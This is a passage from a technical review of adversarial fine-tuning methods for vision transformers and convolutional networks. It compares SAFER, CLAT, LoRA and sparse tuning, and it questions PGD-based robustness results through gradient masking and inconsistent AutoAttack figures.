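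Their analysis also shows that ordinary SAM, which shifts all the weights together, already shifts each layer in proportion to its gradient norm. For example, if two layers have gradient norms of 3 and 4, SAM shifts them by 0.6ρ and 0.8ρ. SAFER therefore ranks layers much as SAM does, and the bigger difference is that SAFER freezes the layers it doesn't select.

Even if SAM helps, lower sharpness alone may not explain why. Müller, Rolnick and colleagues (2023), in *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs*, applied SAM's weight shift only to the adjustable weights of the normalisation layers, typically 0.1% of the total. In ResNets and vision transformers, this could work better than shifting all the weights, which led them to doubt that sharpness is the full explanation. They tested ordinary generalisation, not adversarial training.

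### SAFER's results under PGD

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 at 0.03. The first two columns show results for ordinary adversarial training of all layers, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or SAM. ARD + PRM is a training method for transformers that randomly drops parts of the attention calculation and masks parts of the perturbation.

| Network | PGD-AT, SGD | PGD-AT, SAM | ARD + PRM | SAFER |
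|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% | 68.5% |
| DeiT-S | 51.9% | 53.6% | 52.5% | 70.3% |
| ViT-S | 50.9% | 52.1% | 51.7% | 68.9% |
| ViT-B | 53.0% | 53.6% | 53.8% | 72.0% |
| ConViT-S | 34.6% | 38.7% | 53.1% | 56.6% |
| Swin-S | 48.5% | 51.6% | 50.0% | 52.0% |

Clean accuracy in DeiT-Tiny rose too, from 75.5% with SGD to 82.4% with SAFER. SAFER also improved results when Gopal and colleagues used it to train low-rank adapters.

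The gains differ widely between architectures. SAFER beat the best alternative by 14 to 18 points in the four plain transformers, but by only 3.5 points in ConViT-S and 0.4 in Swin-S, two designs that build in a preference for nearby patches. The gains also vary by dataset. In the same four plain transformers, SAFER beat SAM by 3 to 7 points on CIFAR-100 and 2 to 3 on Imagenette. If a few overfitting layers limited the robustness of transformers in general, SAFER should produce large gains on more than one dataset.

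The absolute figures are also surprising. DeiT-S reaches 70.3%, close to the 71.1% that Gopal and colleagues' CLAT paper lists for an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16, which has more than ten times as many weights. Under AutoAttack, the four plain transformers had a robust accuracy of only 50% to 54%.

### What random layers achieve

Gopal and colleagues tested SAFER's layer selection with two controls. One applied SAFER's training to randomly chosen layers, and the other kept the layers that were sharpest at the start instead of ranking them again. Each cell gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20, then AutoAttack.

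| Layers trained | DeiT-Tiny | ViT-S | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, SGD | 48.1%, 43.6% | 50.9%, 46.4% | 50.2%, 46.9% |
| All, SAM | 54.5%, 45.1% | 52.1%, 48.1% | – |
| Random | 65.5%, 45.4% | 64.4%, 46.2% | 49.7%, 44.4% |
| Sharpest, never re-ranked | 64.5%, 47.5% | 63.1%, 46.2% | 50.5%, 50.2% |
| Sharpest, re-ranked (SAFER) | 68.5%, 50.1% | 68.9%, 50.1% | 53.7%, 52.0% |

In DeiT-Tiny, SAFER gains 20.4 points over SGD under PGD-20. Tuning random layers gives 17.4 of those points, and selecting the sharpest layers adds only 3.0. Under AutoAttack, the total gain is just 6.5 points, with 1.8 from tuning random layers and 4.7 from selecting the sharpest ones.

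Selecting layers therefore helps by a similar amount under both attacks, adding 3 to 5 points under PGD and 4 to 8 under AutoAttack across the three networks. By contrast, the benefit of training any two layers in DeiT-Tiny or ViT-S is large under PGD but nearly disappears under AutoAttack, a pattern that gradient masking could produce. In ViT-S, training random layers did 1.9 points worse under AutoAttack than SAM on all layers.

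The comparison with random layers may also make selecting layers by sharpness look better than it is. Gopal and colleagues ran each experiment at least ten times and reported the lowest accuracy. Results with random layers probably vary more, because they depend on which layers are picked, and greater variation lowers the worst result even if the average is the same. Comparing averages would be fairer. Training the layers with the lowest sharpness would be another useful control, since in the CLAT experiments, training the layers with the lowest criticality index worked better than training random ones.

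Re-ranking the layers had about as much effect as choosing them by sharpness in the first place. In DeiT-Tiny, it added 4.0 points under PGD and 2.6 under AutoAttack. The layers could change only once in this comparison, because fine-tuning lasted 20 epochs and the ranking was updated every ten. As with CLAT, the gain does not come from repairing one fixed set of weak layers. Gopal and colleagues also found that training more than two layers at a time lowered accuracy, especially in ViT-S.

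### Why CLAT and RiFT do worse on transformers

Two layer-selective methods, CLAT and RiFT, left vision transformers less robust than ordinary adversarial training with SGD did. On DeiT-Tiny, robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 48.1% after ordinary adversarial training, 46.3% after CLAT and 44.3% after RiFT. On ViT-S, the figures were 50.9%, 46.1% and 45.9%. On a ResNet-18, SAFER reached 57.0%, only 1.6 points more than CLAT.

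In Gopal and colleagues' RiFT results, DeiT-Tiny lost 3.8 points of robust accuracy. The final mixing step in the published method rules out a loss of more than 0.1 points. The discrepancy suggests that they left out this step or checked it with a different attack.

CLAT's weaker result has been attributed to the way it selects layers, but random layers trained with SAFER's method reached 65.5% on DeiT-Tiny, 19 points more than CLAT. Since random selection uses no information about the layers, most of CLAT's disadvantage under PGD probably comes from its training method. Unlike CLAT, SAFER keeps the classification loss on attacked images, and it adds SAM. Training CLAT's chosen layers with SAFER's method would show whether the criticality index fails on transformers.

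## How does targeted tuning compare with tuning everything, the last layer or low-rank adapters?

CLAT and SAFER rank a network's layers and then train a few of them. Most people who fine-tune a vision network with little compute use simpler methods that don't identify weak layers. They train the last layer, the biases, or small added matrices spread evenly over the network. If this worked as well, there would be little practical reason to look for susceptible layers, meaning those that must be trained adversarially. The results also depend heavily on whether the network was already robust before fine-tuning and whether the tuning images are clean or attacked.

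### What each method trains

A typical layer computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of biases. Full fine-tuning updates every W and b in the network. Last-layer tuning, also called linear probing, trains only the final classifier.

BitFit trains the biases and leaves W alone. If an attack changes the layer's input by Δ, the output changes by

W(x + Δ) + b − (Wx + b) = WΔ,

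so b cancels. New biases can reduce the growth of a perturbation only indirectly, for example by moving values into a range where the next non-linear step responds less.

An adapter is a small network inserted into a block. It shrinks each patch's vector, applies a non-linear function and expands the vector again. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead adds a trainable term to an existing matrix W₀:

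h = W₀x + (α/r) · BAx.

W₀ stays frozen, α is a constant, and A and B are thin matrices, with r rows in A and r columns in B. For a 768 × 768 matrix and r = 16, A and B together contain 24,576 weights, about 4% of the 589,824 in W₀. But BA can change the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions. A variant called DoRA splits W₀ into magnitudes and directions and applies the low-rank change to the directions.

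*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) compared seven fine-tuning strategies on a ViT-Base. The number of weights trained, relative to the network's total, was about 2% for adapters, 1.2% for LoRA, 0.13% for BitFit and 0.01% for the last layer. The other two partial methods, at 0.07% each, were Compacter, which compresses the adapter's matrices, and (IA)³, which only rescales hidden values.

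Training fewer weights does not necessarily save time. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* reports that, on a ViT-B with attacked CIFAR-10 images, full fine-tuning takes 1.12 seconds per step and 6.55 GiB of peak memory, while LoRA takes 1.63 seconds and 6.13 GiB. LoRA uses less memory because the optimiser tracks fewer weights, but it is slower because every step of the attack also passes through the added matrices.

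### A natural start and clean images

Li and colleagues fine-tuned 231 models on clean images only, each starting from a naturally pretrained network. They measured robust accuracy under PGD-15 at 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget, so their results describe how quickly an undefended network becomes fragile. They tested attacks on five datasets and changes of style, such as photographs versus sketches, on a sixth, DomainNet.

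On Caltech256, robust accuracy rose to about 25% by around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. Clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. The pattern was similar for BitFit, LoRA, adapters and full fine-tuning, although robustness fell a little more slowly with LoRA and adapters.

To compare methods, the researchers plotted the clean and robust accuracy of every saved checkpoint. They kept the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both measures, which form the Pareto frontier, and calculated the area under this frontier. A larger area means a method offers better trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy.

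| Dataset | All weights | Last layer | BitFit | (IA)³ | Compacter | Adapter | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Caltech256 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

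Li and colleagues conclude that BitFit suits simple tasks, while methods that update layers in or around the attention part, such as Compacter, suit harder ones. Their table only weakly supports the claim about harder tasks. Compacter beats BitFit by just 0.01 on each of the three harder datasets, and ordinary adapters do worse than full fine-tuning on two of them. The abstract also reports that Compacter is 57.5% above the average on Caltech256, but the scores in the table give 24%, and 57.5% is the figure for Stanford Dogs.

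A method also scores well on the area if one early checkpoint is fairly robust, even if the finished network is not. To benefit from that checkpoint, a user would have to find it by attacking the network repeatedly during fine-tuning, and accept its lower clean accuracy.

In an ablation, the researchers varied the LoRA rank from 1 to 20 and the size of the adapters, and moved the trainable weights between the attention and feed-forward parts. Robustness did not consistently depend on the number or location of the trained weights. However, they compared only final checkpoints, which all had low robust accuracy, so even a real effect of location would have been hard to see.

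They also offer a small theoretical model in which the number of trained weights does matter. A classifier averages d weak features, each with mean ηy and variance 1, where y is the label (−1 or +1) and η is the strength of the feature. Fine-tuning doubles the weight on k of them. They derive that 99% accuracy requires

η ≥ 2.33 / √(k + d),

so training more weights would let the classifier rely on weaker, more fragile features. But if k = d, fine-tuning doubles every weight, which cannot change any prediction, and the requirement should be the same as with k = 0. The derivation counts a feature's original and added contributions as independent, although they come from the same number. The corrected requirement is

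η ≥ 2.33 · √(d + 3k) / (d + k),

which never differs from its value at k = 0 by more than about 6%. The corrected model therefore gives almost no reason to expect robustness to depend on the number of trained weights.

### Where the network starts

Fine-tuning on attacked images helps much more when the network is already robust. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) compared two versions of a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet, one naturally and one adversarially at 4/255. They fine-tuned both with six methods, including visual prompt tuning, which adds trainable vectors alongside the patches in every block. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255, first on CIFAR-10 and then on Caltech256.

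| Weights trained | Natural start, attacked images | Robust start, clean images | Robust start, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.5%, 25.9% | 9.6%, 6.4% | 51.6%, 36.7% |
| Adapters | 29.1%, 10.9% | 8.2%, 9.7% | 52.6%, 46.5% |
| LoRA | 47.7%, 1.1% | 21.6%, 6.5% | 56.3%, 45.2% |
| Biases | 31.2%, 16.1% | 9.4%, 4.1% | 52.9%, 47.2% |
| Prompts | 31.4%, 9.9% | 10.2%, 9.0% | 54.3%, 46.8% |
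| Last layer | 0.2%, 0.5% | 19.9%, 32.7% | 35.8%, 48.2% |

When the starting network was naturally trained, full fine-tuning gave the most robustness on both datasets. Training only the last layer added almost none, much as retraining late layers failed in convolutional networks. When the starting network was already robust, most partial methods beat full fine-tuning. With adapters, the choice of starting network made a difference of 24 points on CIFAR-10 and 36 on Caltech256.

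LoRA's 1.1% on Caltech256 reflects a complete training failure, since its clean accuracy there was also only 1.0%. The result therefore doesn't show that low-rank changes can't provide robustness. A different learning rate might have avoided the failure, although the researchers searched over several.

More pretraining data did not make up for the lack of robust pretraining. CLIP was pretrained on far more images than the ImageNet models, but full fine-tuning it on attacked images reached 45.3% on CIFAR-10 and 5.3% on Caltech256, both lower than when starting from natural ImageNet pretraining. Adversarial pretraining on ImageNet takes a lot of computation, but Hua and colleagues used published weights, so users don't have to repeat it.

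### When the last layer is enough

Tuning only the last layer, an old way to reuse a network, preserved robustness in Shafahi and colleagues' 2019 experiment because the frozen features were robust and already suited the task.

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, however, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that the best layer to tune depends on what has changed in the data. Tuning the first block worked best for noise, blur and other image corruptions, while tuning the last layer worked best when the images stayed the same but their labels changed. The benefit of tuning early layers may not carry over to adversarial perturbations, which also change the input, because an attacker can choose a new perturbation after the tuning. Bakiskan and colleagues had also already tried adversarially retraining a single layer, without success.

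Hua and colleagues later tested when last-layer tuning is enough. When they tuned a robust Swin-B on clean Caltech256 images, its robust accuracy was 47.1% if they trained only the last layer and 0.2% if they trained all the weights. Last-layer tuning gave a clean accuracy only 3 points lower than full tuning. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 8 points lower and its robust accuracy was only 21.9%, probably because the ImageNet features suited these images less well.

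They propose a simple indicator. Tune the network on clean images, once with all weights and once with the last layer, and calculate

transferred accuracy = (last-layer accuracy − full accuracy) / full accuracy.

Transferred robustness is the same ratio for robust accuracy after tuning on attacked images. With Swin-B, the two ratios are −3% and +11% on Caltech256, and −8% and −37% on CIFAR-10. Across five datasets, their correlation was 0.90, so clean training alone could give a user a rough idea of whether last-layer tuning will work. But the correlation is less certain than it looks. The researchers paired every last-layer model with every fully tuned model on the same dataset, so the many points in their plot come from just 51 models, and differences between datasets may produce most of the correlation.

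Tuning only the last layer looks worse under AutoAttack than under PGD. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a robust Swin-B after tuning on attacked images at 8/255.

| Weights trained | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Caltech256, 4/255 | Stanford Dogs, 4/255 | Stanford Dogs, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54.9% | 62.6% | 42.5% | 20.1% |
| Adapters | 50.8% | 66.7% | 68.5% | 36.3% |
| LoRA | 53.0% | 62.8% | 63.3% | 32.4% |
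| Biases | 52.3% | 65.8% | 67.3% | 35.9% |
| Prompts | 52.3% | 66.3% | 67.3% | 34.4% |
| Last layer | 26.6% | 65.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Last layer, then all | 56.3% | 70.4% | 73.5% | 30.9% |

Among the methods in the first six rows, full fine-tuning was the most robust on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB200. Last-layer tuning led only on Stanford Dogs, and only at 4/255, the budget used in pretraining. At 8/255, it was 5 points behind tuning the biases, although it was nearly 3 points ahead under PGD-10 at the same budget. Comparing these methods under PGD alone can therefore rank them in the wrong order.

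Stanford Dogs is also an unusually easy case for frozen features. Its photographs come from ImageNet, so the network had already learned to recognise these breeds and had probably been trained on many of the test images. Clean accuracy was 65.9% after full fine-tuning, compared with 91.6% after tuning only the last layer.

The final row of the table shows a method that Hua and colleagues call robust linear initialisation. They train the last layer on attacked images, then fine-tune the whole network from that starting point. Training the classifier first reduces the risk of damaging robust features, because a new classifier with random weights sends large, poorly directed updates back through the network. Averaged over the five datasets, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.3% to 57.0%.

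More than 6 of those 8.7 points come from Stanford Dogs, where the combination exactly matched tuning the last layer alone under AutoAttack. The second stage apparently changed little there, and the gain came from avoiding the harm that full fine-tuning does. On CIFAR-10, the combination beat ordinary full fine-tuning by 1.4 points. Since it needs no ranking of layers, the combination is a stronger baseline for layer-selective methods.

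### LoRA against CLAT and SAFER

Gopal and colleagues compared CLAT with LoRA on two adversarially trained convolutional networks. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under PGD-10 at 0.03.

| Method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust | WideResNet-34-10, clean | WideResNet-34-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 81.5% | 53.6% | 87.4% | 55.4% |
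| With LoRA | 76.6% | 55.4% | 73.4% | 56.2% |
| With CLAT | 83.9% | 55.4% | 89.0% | 57.1% |

On ResNet-18, LoRA matched CLAT's robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 7.3 points lower. On CIFAR-100, LoRA was slightly more robust (32.4% against 32.0%), but its clean accuracy was nearly 11 points lower. Gopal and colleagues attribute CLAT's advantage to its choice of layers, but the loss function could be a simpler explanation. CLAT's loss includes clean images, while ordinary adversarial training uses attacked ones. If they tuned LoRA with the ordinary loss, that difference alone could explain the gap in clean accuracy.

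The choice of loss can affect accuracy even when the same set of weights is trained. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) compares two ways of combining the clean and adversarial losses while tuning adapters in a robust Swin network. On photographs of birds and dogs, the paper's method gave better clean and robust accuracy than standard adversarial training with several weightings of the two losses. Training LoRA with CLAT's loss, or CLAT's layers with the ordinary loss, would show whether CLAT's results come from its loss or its choice of layers.

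LoRA's clean accuracy on the WideResNet is also suspiciously low. It was 14 points below that of ordinary adversarial training, while robustness was less than 1 point higher. LoRA keeps the original weights, so setting the added matrices to zero would restore the starting network. A smaller low-rank change might have balanced accuracy and robustness better, so these figures may understate what LoRA can do.

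LoRA can also be combined with layer selection, since SAFER can use LoRA or DoRA to update the layers it chooses. Gopal and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 at 0.03. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Network and form of update | Ordinary training, SGD | Ordinary training, SAM | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny, direct | 75.5%, 48.1% | 77.1%, 54.5% | 82.4%, 68.5% |
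| DeiT-Tiny, LoRA | 57.0%, 40.2% | 71.5%, 51.5% | 78.1%, 63.5% |
| DeiT-Tiny, DoRA | 59.7%, 42.9% | 73.3%, 53.8% | 80.2%, 65.6% |
| ViT-B, direct | 83.2%, 53.0% | 84.5%, 53.6% | 86.1%, 72.0% |
| ViT-B, LoRA | 75.5%, 60.7% | 78.8%, 65.1% | 81.4%, 70.2% |
| ViT-B, DoRA | 76.8%, 61.5% | 80.9%, 66.1% | 82.0%, 71.3% |

SAFER had the highest robust accuracy in every row, but its lead over SAM in the ViT-B shrank from 18 points with direct updates to 5 with either kind of low-rank update. Most of the apparent benefit of selecting layers therefore disappears when SAM also trains few weights.

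LoRA's effect is inconsistent. With SGD, it lowered robust accuracy by 8 points in DeiT-Tiny, raised it by 8 in ViT-B and lowered it by 7 in the larger ViT-L, so network size does not explain the difference. AutoAttack results would help clarify LoRA's effect, because SAFER's advantage with direct updates was much smaller under that stronger test than under PGD.

### Training selected weights

Instead of choosing layers, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) chooses individual weights. Its method, SAFT, starts from a naturally pretrained network and runs one epoch of adversarial training to score each weight θᵢ:

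sᵢ = average over (x, y) of | ∂L(x + δ, y) / ∂θᵢ |.

SAFT scores each weight by the average size of its gradient on attacked images. It then trains the highest-scoring 5% or so of the weights in the attention and feed-forward parts and freezes the rest. In the ViT-B, it trained 3.1 million of 85.2 million weights. Unlike LoRA, SAFT does not restrict the combined weight change to a few directions. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

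| Weights trained | ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | ViT-B, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41.2% | 35.9% | 22.6% | 14.9% |
| LoRA | 38.6% | 29.9% | 19.8% | 4.9% |
| SAFT | 41.6% | 33.2% | 21.8% | 14.3% |

SAFT beat LoRA in all four comparisons and came within 3 points of full fine-tuning. On the ViT-B with CIFAR-10, SAFT was slightly more robust than full fine-tuning, but its clean accuracy was 82.6%, compared with 85.0%. DoRA, a better low-rank method than LoRA, reached 40.3% in the same test, closing more than half of the gap between LoRA and SAFT. Training 1% of the weights gave 40.8%.

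SAFT's small advantage over full fine-tuning also depends on the training loss. With MART, a loss that gives more weight to misclassified images, full fine-tuning reached 44.7% and SAFT 40.5%. The researchers suggest that SAFT does better under the ordinary loss because it reduces robust overfitting. Comparing both methods at their best checkpoints would test this directly.

To check the selection rule, they trained a different 5% of the ViT-B's weights in each of three control runs.

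| Rule for choosing 5% of the weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gradients on attacked images (SAFT) | 82.6% | 44.4% |
| Largest gradients on clean images | 54.3% | 25.4% |
| Largest weights | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Random | 52.3% | 11.9% |

These gaps are much larger than any in the CLAT or SAFER controls, but the choice of weights probably explains only part of them. Every run used SGD with the same learning rate, and SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. The top 5% of weights accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient size during adversarial training, whereas a random 5% would account for about 5%. The selected weights could therefore move roughly 13 times as far in total as a random 5%. Random weights might do much better with a higher learning rate or with an optimiser that adjusts each weight's step size.

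The best weights to train also change during training. When the researchers repeated the scoring during SAFT training, the overlap with the original selection fell from about 96% after one epoch to about 56% after ten, then stayed roughly stable. CLAT and SAFER lost accuracy when their initial choice of layers stayed fixed, but SAFT has so far been tested only with a fixed selection. SAFT uses about 15% less peak memory than full fine-tuning but is no faster, because the computer still calculates the gradient for every weight.

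### Placing LoRA in the weakest layers

LoRA can also be targeted by giving more of its weights to susceptible layers. In *Vulnerability-Aware Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Enhanced Adversarial Robustness*, Acharya, Zhu and colleagues use gradients to score how vulnerable each layer and component is to attack. Their "LoRA High" design concentrates the trainable weights in the highest-scoring layers. A second design, "LoRA+Adapter", puts LoRA in the attention parts and adapters in the feed-forward parts. They adversarially trained naturally pretrained networks on four image datasets and report that both designs consistently beat the ordinary versions.

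The paper was submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and later withdrawn. The abstract gives no accuracies, so the size of the improvement is unknown and the result is weak evidence.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach with a method called CAAT, which identifies the weights that contribute most to robustness and fine-tunes only the matrices that contain more than a threshold number of them. CAAT tunes about 6% of a vision transformer's parameters and reduces robustness by 4.3% compared with ordinary adversarial training. They report that it outperforms other lightweight methods while training fewer parameters. An experiment to show that placement is responsible for this advantage would have to give the same number of LoRA weights to the weakest layers, to random layers and to all layers equally, and tune the learning rate separately for each.

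## Do the gains hold against attacks not used in training?

CLAT and SAFER both train networks on PGD-style attacks with a budget of 0.03, and their main results are for PGD at the same budget. A real attacker can use another method, a larger budget or a different kind of change to the image. CLAT selects layers that enlarge the perturbation and SAFER selects layers that are supposedly prone to overfitting, but their advantages under AutoAttack are similar, at roughly 1 to 4 percentage points. Few results exist for attacks that differ more from PGD, and some contradict each other.

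### AutoAttack at the training budget

Gopal and colleagues tested CLAT with AutoAttack at 0.03 on the same six convolutional networks they had tested with PGD. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and compares the gains in robust and clean accuracy.

| Network | PGD-AT | CLAT | Gain, AutoAttack | Gain, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 47.56% | 49.91% | 2.35 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50 | 46.22% | 49.45% | 3.23 | 2.40 |
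| ResNet-18 | 40.48% | 42.86% | 2.38 | 2.43 |
| VGG-19 | 40.42% | 41.72% | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 51.50% | 52.88% | 1.38 | 1.56 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 54.32% | 57.64% | 3.32 | 0.29 |

These gains are about as large as those under PGD and range from 0.9 to 2.7 points on CIFAR-100. CLAT also improved some stronger starting models. It raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 tuned with AutoLoRA, a robust fine-tuning method based on low-rank adapters, from 49.0% to 53.2%. For a WideResNet-70-16 trained with extra images from a diffusion model, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 72.3%.

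In ResNet-18, VGG-19 and WideResNet-34-10, CLAT raised robust accuracy by about as much as clean accuracy. AutoAttack lowers ResNet-18's accuracy by 41 points with or without CLAT. With CLAT, the network classifies more images correctly before the attack, which is a real benefit but looks more like better generalisation than greater resistance to perturbations. In DenseNet-121 and WideResNet-70-16, most of the gain is greater resistance.

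SAFER's results change much more when AutoAttack replaces PGD. The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 0.03, followed by how many points higher accuracy is under PGD-20. "Best alternative" is the better of ARD + PRM and ordinary adversarial training with SAM.

| Network | PGD-AT, SGD | Best alternative | SAFER | Gap, PGD-AT | Gap, SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 43.6% | 46.0% | 50.1% | 4.5 | 18.4 |
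| DeiT-S | 47.1% | 48.3% | 51.6% | 4.8 | 18.7 |
| ViT-S | 46.4% | 48.1% | 50.1% | 4.5 | 18.8 |
| ViT-B | 49.1% | 51.8% | 53.5% | 3.9 | 18.4 |
| ConViT-S | 30.6% | 48.9% | 50.0% | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Swin-S | 44.9% | 47.3% | 50.1% | 3.7 | 1.9 |

SAFER still comes first in every row, but its lead over the best alternative is 1 to 4 points, compared with 14 to 18 on the four plain transformers under PGD. As with CLAT, much of the remaining gain matches the rise in clean accuracy. On DeiT-Tiny, SAFER raised clean accuracy by 6.9 points over SGD and AutoAttack accuracy by 6.5. On DeiT-S and ViT-S, the two gains differ by about 0.1 points.

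For RiFT, Zhu and colleagues state that the method remains effective under AutoAttack, but they give no figures in the main paper.

### What an 18-point gap suggests

SAFER leaves an unusually large gap between PGD and AutoAttack results. On DeiT-Tiny, PGD-20 finds 86% as many successful attacks as AutoAttack after ordinary adversarial training, but only 43% as many after SAFER. Most of the vulnerable images still have an adversarial version within the perturbation budget, but PGD no longer finds it.

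Gradient masking would explain this, because it can make PGD fail without making the network any safer. For example, multiplying all of a network's class scores by 40 changes none of its decisions. But scores of 5 for the correct class and 2 for a wrong one become 200 and 80, which makes the wrong class's probability about e⁻¹²⁰. Single-precision arithmetic rounds that to zero. The loss and its gradient are then exactly zero, so PGD stays at its starting point even if a tiny change to the image would make the wrong class score higher. One of the two PGD versions in AutoAttack avoids this problem by using a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, and Square Attack avoids it by not using gradients.

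There is no evidence that SAFER inflates the scores in this way. A large gradient can also be misleading if it points in an unhelpful direction, for example because the loss surface around each image has become bumpy.

In the appendix to the SAFER paper, Gopal and colleagues check whether PGD needed more steps. Accuracy on DeiT-Tiny was 68.5% after 20 steps, 68.1% after 50 and 68.0% after 100, and they correctly conclude that the attack had converged. This rules out too few steps as the cause of the 18-point gap. It doesn't rule out gradient masking, because an attack that follows a misleading gradient can stop improving even when stronger perturbations exist.

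They also take SAFER's results under AutoAttack as a sign that the method reduces overfitting to the training attack. For the plain transformers on CIFAR-10, the gap suggests the opposite, even though the test attack had the same budget, step size and number of steps as the training attack.

The problem seems to be limited to those networks on that dataset. After SAFER, the same four transformers have gaps of 3 to 7 points on CIFAR-100 and less than 3 on Imagenette. SAM alone doesn't explain the problem. With SAM on all layers, the gap is 9.3 points in DeiT-Tiny but only 4.0 in ViT-S and 1.8 in ViT-B. Choosing layers by sharpness isn't the cause, since randomly chosen layers produced gaps of 18 to 20 points in DeiT-Tiny and ViT-S.

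Separate results for AutoAttack's four attacks would help show why PGD fails on some images that AutoAttack can perturb successfully. If Square Attack, which uses no gradients, succeeds on many of these images, the gradients are misleading PGD. If the version of PGD with a different loss succeeds on them, the main problem is the loss that ordinary PGD maximizes.

CLAT doesn't widen the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy in this way. In DenseNet-121, the gap is 10.6 points before CLAT and 10.7 after, and in ResNet-50 it is 10.1 both times. But these gaps are large for ordinary adversarial training. Ramkumar and colleagues' early-stopped PreAct ResNet-18 lost only 4.6 points between PGD-20 and AutoAttack, whereas CLAT's ResNet-18 baseline loses 13.2. That baseline's PGD figure agrees with Zhu and colleagues' results, which suggests it came from another group's network. If so, the baseline's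 PGD and AutoAttack accuracies may not describe the same weights.

Running PGD for longer closes little of the gap between the PGD and AutoAttack results. With 100 steps, the DenseNet-121 baseline's accuracy fell from 58.2% to 56.9%, still 9 points above its accuracy under AutoAttack. CLAT's advantage at 100 steps was 1.6 points in DenseNet-121 and 1.9 in WideResNet-34-10.

### Figures that cannot all be right

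AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks, so accuracy under AutoAttack should never be higher than accuracy under any one of them. It should also rarely be higher than accuracy under ordinary PGD, which is weaker than AutoAttack's own versions of PGD. Several published figures are inconsistent with these expectations.

In Gopal and colleagues' main SAFER table, accuracy is higher under AutoAttack than under PGD-20 in seven of 120 pairs. The largest difference is for ConViT-S adversarially trained with SAM on CIFAR-10, with 45.0% under AutoAttack and 38.7% under PGD-20. Four of the other six pairs are also for ConViT-S. One pair involves SAFER itself, which they added to another training method for DeiT-Tiny on Imagenette (56.4% under AutoAttack and 50.8% under PGD-20).

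Chance variation between training runs can't easily explain this. Each figure is the lowest from several runs, so if AutoAttack is at least as strong as PGD in every run, its lowest figure can't be higher than PGD's. The same entries appear in Gopal and colleagues' January 2025 preprint, and the appendix doesn't explain them. A typing error or a badly configured AutoAttack could have produced them. A configuration error would be more worrying because it could also affect entries that look normal.

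The figures for FAB, one of AutoAttack's four parts, conflict with the AutoAttack results in both papers. All are for CIFAR-10.

| Network and training | FAB alone | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, PGD-AT | 44.8% | 47.6% |
| DenseNet-121, CLAT | 48.5% | 49.9% |
| WideResNet-34-10, PGD-AT | 40.1% | 51.5% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CLAT | 45.2% | 52.9% |
| DeiT-Tiny, SAFER | 28.2% | 50.1% |
| ViT-S, SAFER | 29.1% | 50.1% |

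Neither paper gives a budget for these FAB tests. FAB looks for the smallest change that fools the network, so a tester has to discard any changes above the budget. Skipping that step would make FAB look much stronger than it is. If the FAB figures are correct at a budget of 0.03, however, the true robust accuracy of SAFER's DeiT-Tiny is at most 28%, and its AutoAttack result is also far too high.

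### Attacks made on another network

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on one network, the source, and applies it to another, the victim. The attack doesn't use the victim's gradients, so it can't be weakened if they are misleading. If transferred perturbations fool the victim more often than PGD on the victim's own gradients (a white-box attack), those gradients must be keeping PGD from finding perturbations that exist.

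Gopal and colleagues found the reverse for both CLAT and SAFER, with higher accuracy under transferred attacks than under white-box ones. They conclude that the networks do not mask their gradients. But this comparison can reveal masking but can't rule it out, because a perturbation fits the weaknesses of the network it was made on and usually loses strength on another. A transferred attack can therefore be weaker than even a poor white-box attack.

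SAFER's DeiT-Tiny, for example, passes the transfer test because its CIFAR-10 accuracy was higher under PGD perturbations from three other transformers (71.8% to 76.2%) than under white-box PGD (68.5%). Yet AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 50.1%.

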